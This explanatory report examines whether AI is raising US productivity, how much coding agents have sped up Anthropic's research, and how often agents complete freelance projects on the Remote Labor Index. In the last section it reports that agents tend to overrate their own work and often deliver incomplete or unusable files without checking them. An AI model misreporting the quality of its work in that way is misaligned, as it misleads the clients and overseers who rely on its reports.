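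Most critics concentrate on research. If AI helps scientists and engineers find new ideas faster, productivity growth could rise, and Acemoglu's 0.66% estimate leaves this out. In *Contra Acemoglu on AI*, a critic on the forum LessWrong objects that the paper claims to cover AI's whole effect on the economy but omits its most important channels. Baily and colleagues see suggestive evidence that generative AI is an "invention in the method of invention", like the microscope, which makes research more efficient. An ordinary invention raises growth only until everyone has adopted it, but one of this sort can go on raising it. Aghion and Bunel also leave research out of their estimate and say it may therefore be a lower bound. They name a risk in the opposite direction too, that the few large companies controlling the data and computing power will keep new competitors out.

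Korinek and colleagues include research in their model and were surprised to find that it adds very little by 2030. In the model, research spending rises from 3.5% of GDP in 2024 to 4.1% in 2030, with or without AI. In the extreme scenario GDP is about a third higher, so research gets about a third more resources. That raises the growth of ideas from 1.67% a year to 2.02%. Ideas also become harder to find as they accumulate. By 2030 the stock of ideas is only 0.6% larger than without AI, and even in the long run a one-third increase in research resources would make it no more than about 10% larger.

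This is a good argument against expecting a sudden jump from research in general, but it is much weaker for research on AI. In the model, new ideas make people more productive but never improve AI or automate anything, because the model takes AI's improvement as an input. Korinek and colleagues say that they probably understate the effect for this reason, and that their model can't produce the runaway growth that some economists consider possible. The extreme scenario depends on the saving per task and the share of exposed tasks, and if AI does speed up AI research, both would rise faster than anyone can infer from past trials.

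## The rise in US productivity growth since 2022 and AI's part in it

US labor productivity grew by about 1.3% a year from 2013 to 2019 and has grown by about 2.4% a year since 2022. Both figures come from *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data*, by Philip Luck of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. If AI caused the whole difference, it added about 3% to output per hour in three years, more than ten times the gain executives reported in the four-country survey. Economists disagree about how much of the increase, if any, comes from AI.

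The 2.4% average depends heavily on the starting year. The March issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026) gives annual changes of −1.5% for 2022, 2.0% for 2023, 3.0% for 2024 and 2.2% for 2025. The last three average 2.4%, but including 2022 lowers the average to 1.4%, hardly better than the 2010s. The end of 2019 is a fairer starting point because it comes before the pandemic's disruptions. From then until mid-2026, productivity grew by 2.1% a year, according to the September issue of the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Productivity and Costs* (2026). That is faster than the 1.5% a year of the previous business cycle (2007 to 2019) and equal to the average since 1947, so growth has returned to its postwar norm after a weak decade.

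On November 5 the Bureau of Labor Statistics reported that US nonfarm productivity grew 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026. Forecasters had expected 2.8%, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *U.S. Nonfarm Productivity Jumped 3.6%, Well Above Forecasts* (2026). Growth measured over the previous four quarters was lower and slowed during the year. It was 2.9% in the first quarter (The Productivity Institute, *Q1 2026*, 2026), 2.2% in the second and 2.1% in the third (Bureau of Labor Statistics, *Nonfarm business productivity up 2.1 percent*).

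### How statisticians build the figure, and why they keep revising it

The Bureau of Labor Statistics calculates labor productivity by dividing an index of real output by an index of hours worked. Output is GDP excluding government, nonprofits, households and farms, which leaves about three quarters of the economy. The hours come mainly from a monthly survey that asks employers how many jobs they have and how many hours they pay for. The Bureau subtracts paid leave, adds off-the-clock work, and uses a separate household survey for the self-employed.

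It then reports each quarter's change at an annual rate. Growth of 3.6% means output per hour rose by about 0.9% in three months. An error of a quarter of a percent in either output or hours therefore changes the reported growth rate by about one percentage point. Revisions of that size are common.

| Quarter | Successive official estimates of growth (annual rate) |
|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2025 | 4.9%, then 5.2% |
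| Fourth quarter of 2025 | 2.8%, then 1.8%, then 1.6% |
| First quarter of 2026 | 0.8%, then 0.3%, then 0.8% |
| Second quarter of 2026 | 1.4%, then 2.1% |
| Third quarter of 2026 | 3.6% (preliminary) |

Some revisions to productivity come from changes in estimated hours worked. Each year the Bureau of Labor Statistics corrects its employer survey against a much fuller count of jobs. In March 2026 this correction lowered estimated hours for every quarter from spring 2024 to autumn 2025 and left output unchanged, which raised estimated productivity growth since the end of 2019 from 2.0% to 2.2% a year.

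Other revisions come from output. On March 24, FloorDaily's *Labor Productivity Rose 1.8% in Q4 2025* (2026) reported that the Bureau had cut its fourth-quarter figure to 1.8% from the 2.8% it had published less than three weeks earlier. Its estimate of hours hadn't changed, but its estimate of output growth had fallen from 2.6% to 1.5%. In June, Quartz (2026) reported a similar cut for the first quarter of 2026, but the Bureau had reversed it by August.

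The Bureau is also still revising the job counts behind the latest quarters. Econbrowser's *The Employment Release and Business Cycle Indicators* (2026) notes that in December the Bureau removed a total of 135,000 jobs from its estimates for the previous two months. Fewer jobs usually mean fewer hours worked, so the next correction may raise measured productivity for late 2026.

### How AI investment can raise GDP without making workers more productive

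Highfill and Samuels (2026) note in *Early Estimates of the Impact of AI Within BEA's Industry Economic Accounts* that the US national accounts have no separate category for AI. The accounts record a data center as investment and a chatbot subscription as an ordinary purchase. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) explain how the accounts record AI investment and production in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*.

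Suppose a company builds a data center for $10 billion, including $6 billion of imported chips. Investment rises by $10 billion, but GDP rises by $4 billion because it counts only domestic production. American builders, electricians and equipment makers produce that $4 billion. If they produce $100 an hour, the same as the average worker, GDP and hours worked rise in the same proportion, so output per hour doesn't change.

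The effect changes once the data center opens. It may sell a billion dollars of computing a year with a few dozen staff, which raises output and adds almost no hours. Measured labor productivity rises, and the extra output is real, but workers elsewhere, such as accountants and nurses, don't get more done as a result. TFP is the better measure here because it subtracts what the additional capital contributed.

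Total factor productivity (TFP) growth has been weak recently. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total Factor Productivity* (2026) reports growth of 0.8% in 2025, the second straight year of slowing. Based on the Bureau's figures, roughly 0.9 points of that year's 2.2% rise in output per hour came from more capital per hour, and 0.4 points came from a shift toward more skilled or experienced workers. AI use was spreading quickly in 2024 and 2025, so if it had been behind the pickup in productivity growth, TFP growth should have been rising in those years.

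Data centers don't explain the whole pickup either. CSIS finds that total capital input has grown more slowly since the pandemic than from 2013 to 2019, despite the spending on chips.

### Old causes, spare staff or an AI payoff

Carollo and colleagues, the Federal Reserve staff economists, think the rise in productivity growth mostly predates current AI. The timing supports them, since the best recent year for productivity growth was 2024, when Americans used generative AI in only about 4% of their working hours, by Bick, Blandin and Deming's estimate. The economists still expect AI to have "large and persistent productivity effects" later, as the data centers open and firms learn to use the technology. They also mention that software prices have risen, perhaps in part because products now include AI features. If statisticians record an improvement in a product as a price increase, some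 of AI's contribution is counted as inflation instead of output.

Luck argues for a more specific cause, which economists call labor hoarding. Many firms kept more people than they needed in 2020 and 2021 because they expected demand to recover. If a firm needs 95 people and employs 100, its output per person will rise by about 5% when five of them leave, without any new technology. Labor input has grown about 1.3 percentage points a year more slowly than it did from 2013 to 2019, while output growth has barely changed. In the technology boom of 1995 to 2000, by contrast, output growth rose from its usual 3% a year to about 5%. Luck thinks today's pattern looks more like the recovery after 2009, when output grew slowly and hours fell. Yotzov and colleagues' partners at the Bank of England explain most of the recent rise in British productivity in the same way.

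This explains the jump from 2022 to 2024 well, but some of the supporting evidence is weaker than it looks. Luck writes that hours are falling, although the Bureau's figures show them rising 1.1% in 2023, staying flat in 2024 and rising 0.4% in 2025. Luck also compares labor productivity growth of roughly 2.5% with the San Francisco Fed's estimate of TFP growth, which removes the effect of working people and machines harder and was only 0.07% in the year to early 2026. Most of that gap arises because TFP excludes the contribution of extra capital, not because people worked harder. The appropriate comparison is with ordinary TFP growth of 0.8%, which leaves a much smaller gap.

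Hoarding also has a limit as an explanation, because firms that take on spare staff and later let them go end up where they started. Its effect on productivity should therefore cancel out between 2019 and now, yet productivity has grown faster over that period than in the cycle before it. Jason Furman, an economist whose analysis Imas summarizes, calculated in March that output per hour was 2.2% above the level the Congressional Budget Office had forecast in January 2020. Unless firms now have fewer spare staff than they did before the pandemic, something else must account for that 2.2%, and AI could be part of it but needn't be.

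Erik Brynjolfsson, who led the study of customer support agents, argued in the *Financial Times* in February 2026 that AI's productivity gains had finally become visible in the data. He cited the Bureau's recent revision, which cut job growth by about 403,000 while GDP had kept growing strongly. He put productivity growth in 2025 at about 2.7%, nearly twice the average of the previous decade. Furman, who had been skeptical, came round to this view in early March, as did Imas.

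All three changed or confirmed their views based on numbers that were soon revised. By March 24 the Bureau put 2025 growth at 2.1% for the annual average and 2.5% from the fourth quarter of 2024 to the fourth quarter of 2025. The cut in hours that impressed Imas largely remains, so the revision doesn't undo his argument. But firms that were shedding spare staff would also produce the same output in fewer hours, and Brynjolfsson and Luck are largely interpreting the same fact.

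The Congressional Budget Office added a productivity boost from AI to its baseline forecast in February 2026. Luck estimates that the government could have to borrow about $2.2 trillion more than planned over ten years if the recent gains turn out to be a temporary result of slower hiring.

### The industry evidence

National totals can't settle this, because each explanation can produce the same total. The explanations do differ on which industries should gain and when.

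| If the pickup comes from | Productivity should have risen most | Over time, growth should |
|---|---|---|
| Causes older than generative AI | In industries with no particular link to AI use | Start early and not respond as AI spreads |
| Spare staff leaving | Where firms kept the most extra workers in 2021 | Fall back once staffing is normal |
| Data center investment | In computing services, with little extra TFP | Follow the opening of new data centers |
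| People using AI at work | Where staff use AI most, with TFP rising too | Increase as use becomes heavier |

Luck tested two of these explanations against each other. He used six measures of how exposed an industry is to AI, one built from about two million conversations with Claude. None predicted which industries slowed their use of labor after 2022 or which had faster productivity growth through 2024. A measure of how many extra workers an industry had kept through 2021 did predict the slowdown in labor, even when Luck included the AI measures in the same regression.

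This is the best evidence for the hoarding account, though the data end in 2024, before most firms had access to capable agents. Luck accepts that AI could be having large effects inside firms that industry data don't yet show, but the test rules out an effect big enough by 2024 to show in the figures for whole industries. The Bureau has since published industry figures for 2025 in its *Total Factor Productivity for Major Industries News Release*, so researchers can now extend the test by a year.

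Other researchers have found at least some connection between AI and productivity. Bick, Blandin and Deming compared industries and found a weak link between time saved with AI and faster productivity growth. Highfill and Samuels, who work at the agency that compiles US GDP, found in their main model that AI raises an industry's productivity and reduces the inputs it needs, although the result is less robust in an alternative version. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *Goldman finds ‘no meaningful relationship between AI and productivity’* that Goldman Sachs found no meaningful relationship across the economy, but gains of around 30% in two specific uses.

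Recent productivity figures for single industries don't show what caused the gains. Output per hour rose by 4.4% in wholesale trade and 2.9% in retail in 2025, with hours falling in both. A retailer could achieve this by using AI, adding self-checkout, or not replacing people who quit. A more informative study would compare firms in the same industry that had similar staffing in 2021 but differ in how heavily they use AI. If the heavy users' output were growing faster, and not just their payrolls shrinking, labor hoarding would be a poor explanation for the gains.

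Based on data through 2025, AI probably accounts for a small part of the pickup. It could account for more of the growth in 2026, which workers who left in 2023 can't explain. But a single strong quarter that the Bureau has yet to revise is weak evidence.

### The Solow paradox and the productivity J-curve

Economists saw a similar pattern with computers. The Solow paradox, named after a 1987 remark by Robert Solow, describes firms buying a new technology in large quantities while national productivity growth stays low. From 1987 to 1995, personal computers were already common in offices, but US productivity grew by only about 1.5% a year. Its growth then surged in the late 1990s.

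The historian Paul David suggested in 1990 that the same thing had happened with electricity. Factories at first replaced their steam engine with one large electric motor, changed nothing else, and gained little. The big gains came later, when they gave each machine its own motor and could lay out the building to suit the work. Baily and colleagues write that bringing a revolutionary technology into an economy has historically been "a protracted process".

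Brynjolfsson, Daniel Rock and Chad Syverson added an argument about measurement called the productivity J-curve. To get much out of a technology like AI, a firm has to redesign its procedures, clean up its data and train its staff. This work is an investment, like building a factory. But statisticians count a new factory as output, while they mostly count the hours spent on reorganization as a cost without any output. Measured productivity therefore dips while firms invest and rises when the investment pays off, in the shape of a J.

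A hypothetical firm has 100 employees who each bring in $100,000 a year. It moves ten of them to reorganizing the work around AI in the first year and five in the second. Everyone else becomes more productive as the changes take effect.

| Year | People serving customers | Sales per person serving customers | Measured output per employee | Output per employee, counting reorganization at cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
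| 0 | 100 | $100,000 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| 1 | 90 | $100,000 | $90,000 | $100,000 |
| 2 | 95 | $110,000 | $104,500 | $109,500 |
| 3 | 100 | $120,000 | $120,000 | $120,000 |

Measured productivity falls by 10% in the first year, then rises by 16% and 15%. When the reorganization is counted, productivity is flat in the first year and grows by about 10% in each of the next two. The official figure therefore understates growth in the first year and overstates it in the next two. These errors can be large. Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson estimate that counting the hidden investment that went with computers and software would make the level of US TFP 15.9% higher than the official figure.

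AI shows some sign of the same process. Imas cites research by Kristina McElheran and colleagues suggesting that the cost of integrating AI tools can hide their gains. He also summarizes a study of more than 12,000 European firms between 2019 and 2024, in which adopting AI raised labor productivity by 4% on average. The gain was 5.9 points larger for each extra percentage point firms spent on workforce training. Some of the new tasks that Danish chatbot users reported were also investments of this kind.

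It is much less clear that American firms have invested enough for a big payoff to be due. The median company in Baslandze and colleagues' survey spent only $2,000 on AI in 2025, so it is unlikely to have devoted a tenth of its staff to reorganizing around AI. The expected dip in productivity is also missing. Productivity fell in 2022, but ChatGPT came out only in November of that year, and productivity growth since then has been faster than in the 2010s. Perhaps the departure of spare staff hid the dip, but then labor hoarding must also help explain the rise in productivity growth.

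That last move illustrates a problem with the J-curve as an argument, which is that it can explain low productivity growth as a sign that firms are still investing and high growth as a sign that the payoff has started. The National Academies' *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Work* (2025) said that AI's minimal effect on aggregate productivity was "to be expected" given low adoption and that the effect this decade could be quite large. Both statements are reasonable and may well be true, but together they fit almost any data from the next few years. In the example, a firm whose reorganization achieved nothing would have had the same first year as the firm that succeeded.

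The J-curve explanation can be tested if its defenders commit to predictions in advance. Surveys could measure hidden investment by counting hours of training and staff assigned to redesigning procedures. The firms that invested most in 2024 and 2025 should first fall behind similar firms and then overtake them by a stated date. The hoarding explanation already has a rough deadline, because firms can let their spare staff go only once.

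Brynjolfsson has bet $400 against Robert Gordon, an economist who doubts that new technology will bring back rapid growth, on how fast US productivity will grow this decade (Marketplace, 2025). The bet will show which of them forecast productivity better, but Brynjolfsson could win because firms hired cautiously and built many data centers.

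## Eight times as much code at Anthropic, and how much more research

In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's engineers merged about eight times as much code per person per day as they had from 2021 to 2024. The figure comes from Anthropic's *When AI builds itself*, published that June, and it is far larger than any gain in the field studies of other companies. Timelines depend on how much more research those people now do, because AI research produces the next models.

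In July, Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, concluded that coding agents probably let Anthropic's researchers get about 2.5 times as much done. AI progress would speed up by less than that, because it also depends on computing power. Anthropic's estimate in April was lower than Kwa's, but in November the company told prospective shareholders that it might soon cross the threshold it had set for a dramatic speedup.

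### What the eightfold figure counts

Anthropic's count of lines of code merged per active contributor was flat through 2024, then rose to 2.5 times the old level in late 2025, 5.8 times in early 2026 and 8 times in the spring. Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of merged code before Claude Code came out in February 2025, and more than 80% by May 2026.

Anthropic says the eightfold rise is "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because lines of code measure quantity, not quality. Kwa adds that the figure is total code divided by the number of contributors, so a few very prolific people could account for much of the rise. A contributor is anyone who has merged code in the past twelve months. If most of the extra code went into Anthropic's products, its research would have sped up less.

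### From code to research output

Coding is only part of a researcher's job. Kwa assumes that before AI it took half the time, with the rest going to thinking, writing, planning experiments and talking to colleagues. His simplest model is the Cobb-Douglas function, which economists use for output that needs more than one input:

research output = (code)^0.5 × (other work)^0.5.

If code rises eightfold and other work stays the same, research output rises by 8^0.5, or 2.83 times. The simpler formula for a worker's week, which holds the mix of tasks fixed, gives only 1.78 times when half the job is coding and coding becomes eight times as fast. Kwa's figure is higher because the researchers in his model produce more of whatever has become quicker to produce.

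The weak point of this model seems to be its assumption about how well extra code can make up for a lack of other work. Kwa therefore also used the kind of function that Demirer and colleagues applied to shipping software, but let the elasticity of substitution σ take any value:

research output = [½ × (code)^ρ + ½ × (other work)^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ.

At σ = 1, the formula reduces to the simple model. For each σ, Kwa calculated how much more productive an hour of coding must have become for researchers to produce eight times as much code, assuming they divide their time optimally.

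| Elasticity σ | Speedup of an hour of coding | Share of time now spent coding | Research output per person |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 114 times | 3.5% | 2.56 times |
| 0.5 | 23 times | 17% | 2.75 times |
| 1 | 8 times | 50% | 2.83 times |
| 2 | 4.8 times | 83% | 2.91 times |
| 3 | 4.2 times | 95% | 3.07 times |

The last column barely changes because the eightfold figure already reflects how researchers shifted their time between coding and other work. If other work holds them back (σ = 0.5), they cut coding from half of their time to a sixth and spend the freed hours on that other work, so coding must have become 23 times as fast for total code to rise eightfold. If code can replace other work (σ = 2), they spend most of their time coding, and a speedup of 4.8 is enough. In both cases they do a bit less than three times as much research as before.

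This stability is partly luck. Kwa shows that the effect of σ almost vanishes when code output has risen by about e², or 7.4 times, and eight is close to that. If contributors had merged 20 times as much code, moving σ from 1 to 2 would have raised the estimate from 4.5 to 6.0. The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of time spent coding. With a share of 30% instead of 50%, the simple model gives 1.9, and with 70% it gives 4.3. Kwa chose 50% because it was roughly the median of what the people he asked found reasonable.

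He also uses the table to rule out low values of σ, since it is implausible that Anthropic's researchers spend only 3.5% of their time coding. But Demirer and colleagues estimated σ at 0.25 for ordinary software production. At that value, an hour of coding would have to be about 270 times as productive as before, and researchers would spend less than 2% of their time on it. Research may be more flexible than shipping software, or people at Anthropic may write more code than their research can use. In the second case, the assumption that they divide their time well is wrong, and so is the estimate of 2.83.

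### The discounts

In the first adjustment, Kwa assumes that AI speeds up routine, low-stakes code 8-fold but high-stakes code, where mistakes are serious, only 2-fold. Research output then rises by a factor of 2.33 to 2.66, depending on how much of the coding was low-stakes to begin with.

AI may use more lines of code to do the same thing. In METR's 2025 trial, the ten developers who finished tasks under both conditions wrote 1.83 times as many lines when they could use AI, with an interval from 1.22 to 2.57. Dividing by 1.83 lowers Anthropic's code output from 8 to about 4.4 times the old level, and its research output to between 1.84 and 2.08 times. Kwa doubts that wordiness explains much more than this. AI was already writing most of Anthropic's code at the end of 2025, when code output was 2.5 times the old level, and he doesn't think the newer models are much wordier. He concedes that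 researchers who no longer have time to read the code may let it bloat.

Some of the extra code is barely useful work that researchers would never have done by hand. Kwa's examples from METR include diagramming all the dependencies between a project's tasks and redoing a project's entire statistical analysis for one sanity check. Anthropic says that in April Claude shipped over 800 fixes for a class of errors. The supervising engineer thought this would have taken a person four years, so presumably nobody would have done it by hand.

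The general model already assumes that each extra line is worth less than the last, so Kwa would discount further only if people write more low-value code than the model predicts. He also puts a minimum on the value of such code. Someone who spends an hour on a tool that AI builds 25 times as fast must think the tool is worth at least as much as an hour's work on core code by hand. The tool is therefore worth at least 4% as much as core code that would take as long to write by hand.

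These models all assume that people divide their time to get the most research done, but people may write some code because they enjoy it. Coding with agents can be more enjoyable than thinking about a failed experiment, and the developers in the 2025 trial kept using AI on tasks where it slowed them down. Kwa doesn't estimate the size of this effect, but he expects it to grow as AI gets faster, whereas wordiness is closer to a fixed factor.

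All of these figures assume that AI helps only with code. If it also makes other work 1.3 times as fast, the simple estimate rises from 2.83 to 3.22.

Nate Rush of METR, who worked on the 2025 trial, agreed in a comment on a draft that researchers' output could plausibly have doubled, but thought that Kwa had drawn too much from one number and that "no single metric is going to tell us what's going on fully". If AI code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value, Rush wrote, the real increase in code is closer to 2.5 times. In the simple model, that gives only 1.6 times the research.

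Rush's numbers and Kwa's 1.83 are all guesses, and we would learn far more from sampling old and new code than from further modeling. Anthropic could have someone remove unnecessary lines from both and compare what is left. Until then, a range of about 1.5 to 3 is easier to defend than any single figure.

### From researchers' output to the pace of research

New ideas in AI need testing, and tests need computing power. Kwa borrows a rough formula from Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher:

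pace of research = (researchers' output)^0.55 × (computing power)^0.45.

With the same computing power, 2.83 times the output gives 2.83^0.55 = 1.77 times the pace. Doubling the pace would take 3.5 times the output. The same formula converts the other estimates.

| Assumption | Researchers' output | Pace of research |
|---|---|---|
| Eight times the code, all equally useful | 2.83 times | 1.77 times |
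| AI helps less with high-stakes code | 2.33 to 2.66 times | 1.6 to 1.7 times |
| The same, with wordier code | 1.84 to 2.08 times | 1.4 to 1.5 times |
| Rush's rough figures | 1.6 times | 1.3 times |
| The median answer of Anthropic's research staff | 4 times | 2.1 times |

The last row comes from a March poll of 130 people, who compared their output using Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, with their output using no AI. Anthropic expects the true gain was somewhat lower. METR tested a later model in the summer and told the company it suspected the same.

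When Anthropic announced Mythos Preview in April, it wrote, in a passage Kwa quotes, that AI's contribution was "well short of a sustained, AI-attributable doubling of the overall pace" of its progress. In the system card, the technical report that accompanied the model, Anthropic estimated that a fourfold gain in output less than doubled the pace, and that doubling it would take a gain roughly ten times larger. If that means a 40-fold gain, the exponent in Greenblatt's formula would be about 0.19 instead of 0.55, and a fourfold gain would make progress only 1.3 times as fast.

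So Kwa and Anthropic agree fairly well on how much more researchers produce, and differ mostly on how much that matters when computing power stays the same. There is little evidence for either exponent, since Greenblatt's is a personal estimate and Anthropic hasn't published the calculation behind its own. Anthropic also stresses that returns to research effort diminish over time, which would lower the exponent.

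Its other arguments relied on experience inside the company. Staff had made several early claims that the model had produced a major research result alone. When Anthropic checked, it found that the contributions were real but smaller than they had first seemed. In some cases, the model had reliably carried out an approach that a person had specified. In a survey of 18 employees, one thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher.

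Anthropic's index of benchmark scores did show progress speeding up before Mythos Preview, by a factor of 1.86 to 4.3 depending on where the comparison starts. After interviewing the people involved, the company attributed this to human research. That is possible, because AI can improve faster without doing the research itself. Epoch AI, which tracks AI progress, found that three of four capability measures had accelerated since 2023 and traced the change to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering.

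*My picture of the present in AI*, a forum post from just before the announcement, estimates that AI made research engineering at OpenAI and Anthropic about 1.6 times as fast, up from 1.4 times at the start of the year. In a May review of an earlier Anthropic risk report, METR (2026) judged the company's staff survey to be little evidence either way. It also objected that Anthropic had overlooked the possibility that AI could greatly speed up research well before it could do all of the research.

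### The part of research that AI does worst

In the models that treat code and other work as complements, the tasks AI doesn't speed up limit overall output. Human code review has already become a bottleneck at Anthropic, as it had at the software company with the mandate. The harder limit is judgment about which experiments to run and which results to believe.

Models are now excellent at improving a metric that someone else has chosen. Anthropic gives each new model a program that trains a small AI model and asks for a faster version. Claude Opus 4 made the program three times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours to make it four times as fast. In another project, agents had to find a way for a weak model to supervise a stronger one. They closed 97% of the gap between the worst and best possible results,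 whereas two human researchers closed 23% in about a week. But people had picked the problem and written the scoring rules, and the result didn't transfer cleanly to full-size models.

Anthropic also tried to test judgment directly. It showed models the work leading up to 129 moments in real research sessions when the researcher had gone down a wrong path, and asked them for the next step. A second model, which could see how each session had ended, preferred the AI's suggestion to the researcher's 51% of the time for the best model of November 2025 and 64% of the time for Mythos Preview. This sample favored the models, since it included only moments when the researcher had chosen badly. When the researcher's move had been strong, the models did better only about 20% of the time. The rise from 51% to 64% is some evidence that judgment is improving, though a model did the grading.

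An internal test called CoBench supports the same conclusion. It gives a model the company's code, logs and messages from a past date and asks for the cause of a problem that engineers later solved. Anthropic thinks a model that could replace its research staff would score at least 85%. According to *Anthropic Risk Report*, by the blogger thezvi, Anthropic's best internal model scored 62.8% this summer, compared with 54.8% for Mythos Preview.

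### What Anthropic and METR have reported since

In its August risk report, Anthropic still judged that the pace of progress hadn't doubled, but according to SiliconANGLE it was "less confident in this assessment" than before. In September, in the system card for Claude Mythos 5.1, the company said its own use of AI was a key factor in "maintaining the current rate of progress", with no clear sign of dramatic acceleration beyond that. It warned that its indicators lag and might not show a very recent change. Anthropic now thinks the jump at Mythos Preview was a one-time event and that progress then returned to its earlier rate from a higher level.

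The most recent evidence is METR's November estimate that Anthropic improves its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did a year earlier. Anthropic provided about 11 weeks of internal data, up to late October, and interviews with staff. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that the researchers believe much of the increase is due to AI. Outsiders can't check this because of Anthropic's redactions. METR says much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both organizations were quite uncertain what to make of it.

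That same week Anthropic wrote in the filing for its stock market listing that it "may imminently meet" its threshold for dramatic acceleration. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains that meeting it requires overall progress to be twice as fast as the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to research, and AI must plausibly be the reason. From her reading of METR's report, she thinks Anthropic has already crossed the threshold. She works at METR but didn't take part in the investigation or see the report's redacted parts.

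She may well be right, but METR's finding doesn't establish it. METR compared this year with last year, when AI was already helping, so a doubling would be more impressive. But models have improved fastest on well-specified tasks, so overall progress has probably sped up by less.

### Why this case matters for timelines

If AI research goes faster, later models arrive sooner. If transformative AI needs ten more years of progress at the old pace, it would take under eight years at 1.3 times that pace and five years at twice the pace. The models that arrive sooner would then speed up research further, shortening the time again.

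People disagree about how far this could go. Anthropic treats a doubling of the pace as an early warning. In a passage that thezvi quotes, it fears that AI research could compound until a single year brings progress equivalent to a thousandfold to ten-billionfold increase in scale. Cotra calculates that a naive extrapolation of compounding acceleration implies superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, within a year. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* examines whether better software alone could sustain such a loop with a fixed stock of chips. Skeptics expect hardware to become the bottleneck, and a low exponent on researchers' output, like the one Anthropic's April estimate implies, would support their view. But the stock of chips is currently growing. Kwa estimates that computing power grows about threefold a year, which by Greenblatt's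 formula multiplies the pace by 1.6 each year even without any help from AI.

None of this would show up in national statistics at first. Suppose the AI companies employ 10,000 researchers at a cost of $1 million each a year, and AI doubles what they produce. Valued at what it would have cost to get without AI, the extra output would be worth $10 billion a year, or about 0.03% of US GDP. The Bureau of Labor Statistics often revises its estimates of quarterly productivity growth by more than ten times that. Most of the $10 billion wouldn't be counted anyway, because national accounts generally value the research a company does for itself at its cost, and the salaries haven't changed. The gain would enter the figures only when customers bought the resulting models and got more done with them.

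## How often AI completes whole freelance projects

Most of the trials and company studies measured how much more people produce when they have AI. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) instead tested AI agents working alone on 240 projects that professionals had already completed. Human judges compared each agent's result with the professional's. In October 2025 the best agent matched the professional on 2.5% of the projects. In November 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 did so on 41.3%.

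### The projects and the judges

The nonprofit Center for AI Safety and the data company Scale AI built the index. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork and bought samples of their past work, for $41 each on average. After several rounds of checking, 240 of about 550 projects remained, including some from outside Upwork. Each project has a written brief, the files needed to do the work and the professional's finished product.

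The projects include 3D models, architecture, graphic design, video, audio, data analysis, web applications and games. One client wants an existing engagement ring redrawn with a differently cut stone, as a 3D model and as realistic pictures in two kinds of gold. Another supplies a voiceover and asks for a one-minute animated advertisement for a tree-care company.

The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200. The means are higher, at 28.9 hours and $633, because a few projects took more than 100 hours or cost more than $10,000. On average, the projects took more than twice as long as the tasks in comparable earlier benchmarks.

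An agent receives the brief, the files and a list of acceptable file formats, and works alone until it delivers something. Three judges compare its work with the professional's. The agent succeeds if at least two of them think that its work satisfies the brief as well as the professional's does and that a reasonable client would accept it. The **automation rate** is the share of projects on which the agent succeeds.

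The judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weak evidence that they agree on which projects deserve to pass. Nearly every project failed, and two judges who each accepted a random 3% of projects would also agree about 94% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues did recheck every deliverable that the judges accepted. They expect agreement to fall as AI's work becomes more complex, and agreement matters more now that agents pass a large share of the projects.

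### Why agents failed in 2025

The best agent at launch, Butterfly Effect's Manus, completed six of the 240 projects (2.5%), which accounted for 1.2% of the total price. OpenAI's GPT-5 completed 1.7% of the projects. Mazeika and colleagues sorted the judges' written reasons from roughly 400 evaluations into four kinds of fault, and one deliverable could have several.

| Fault | Share of deliverables |
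|---|---|
| Poor quality | 45.6% |
| Incomplete work | 35.7% |
| Corrupted or unusable files | 17.6% |
| Inconsistencies between files | 14.8% |

In some of the failures, agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client wanted eight minutes, made childlike drawings from basic geometric shapes, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next. Many of these faults would be obvious to anyone who opened the file, but the agents often couldn't check their own work, especially when it was visual or interactive. They did best at making sound effects, separating vocals from music, designing logos, writing reports and programming interactive charts.

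The researchers also had judges compare agents with one another, which gives partial credit for getting closer to an acceptable result. By that measure, newer models were generally better than older ones, though almost all of their work still failed and the automation rate had not yet improved much.

### From 2.5% to 41.3%

| Agent | When published | Automation rate | Projects out of 240 |
|---|---|---|---|
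| Manus | October 2025 | 2.5% | 6 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | Before July 2026 | 4.2% | 10 |
| GPT-5.5 | July 2026 | 6.3% | 15 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | July 2026 | 8.3% | 20 |
| Claude Fable 5 | July 2026 | 15.8% | 38 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | November 2026 | 17.9% | 43 |
| GPT-6 Astra | November 2026 | 20.8% | 50 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | November 2026 | 21.3% | 51 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | November 2026 | 41.3% | 99 |

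Anthropic released Fable 5.2 on November 9 with *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). The last four scores come from the model's product page, *Claude Fable 5.2*. Fable 5.2 ran at "high" effort, which isn't its highest setting, so it may be able to score higher than 41.3%.

With 240 projects, a score near 41% has a margin of error of about six points either way. The gap between Fable 5.2 and the others is far too large to be due to chance, but Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra differ by only one project, which could easily be chance.

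Better models and a more generous test setup both contributed to the rise up to July. At launch, agents could spend at most $30 per project, according to Scale Labs' *Remote Labor Index (RLI)*. In the July update, the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, each agent had a desktop computer with over 30 professional programs, up to 24 hours per project and a budget of $50, or $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to run. A second agent acted as a demanding client, opening the files and asking for changes until it approved the work or the money ran out. The researchers found this useful because agents tend to overrate their own work.

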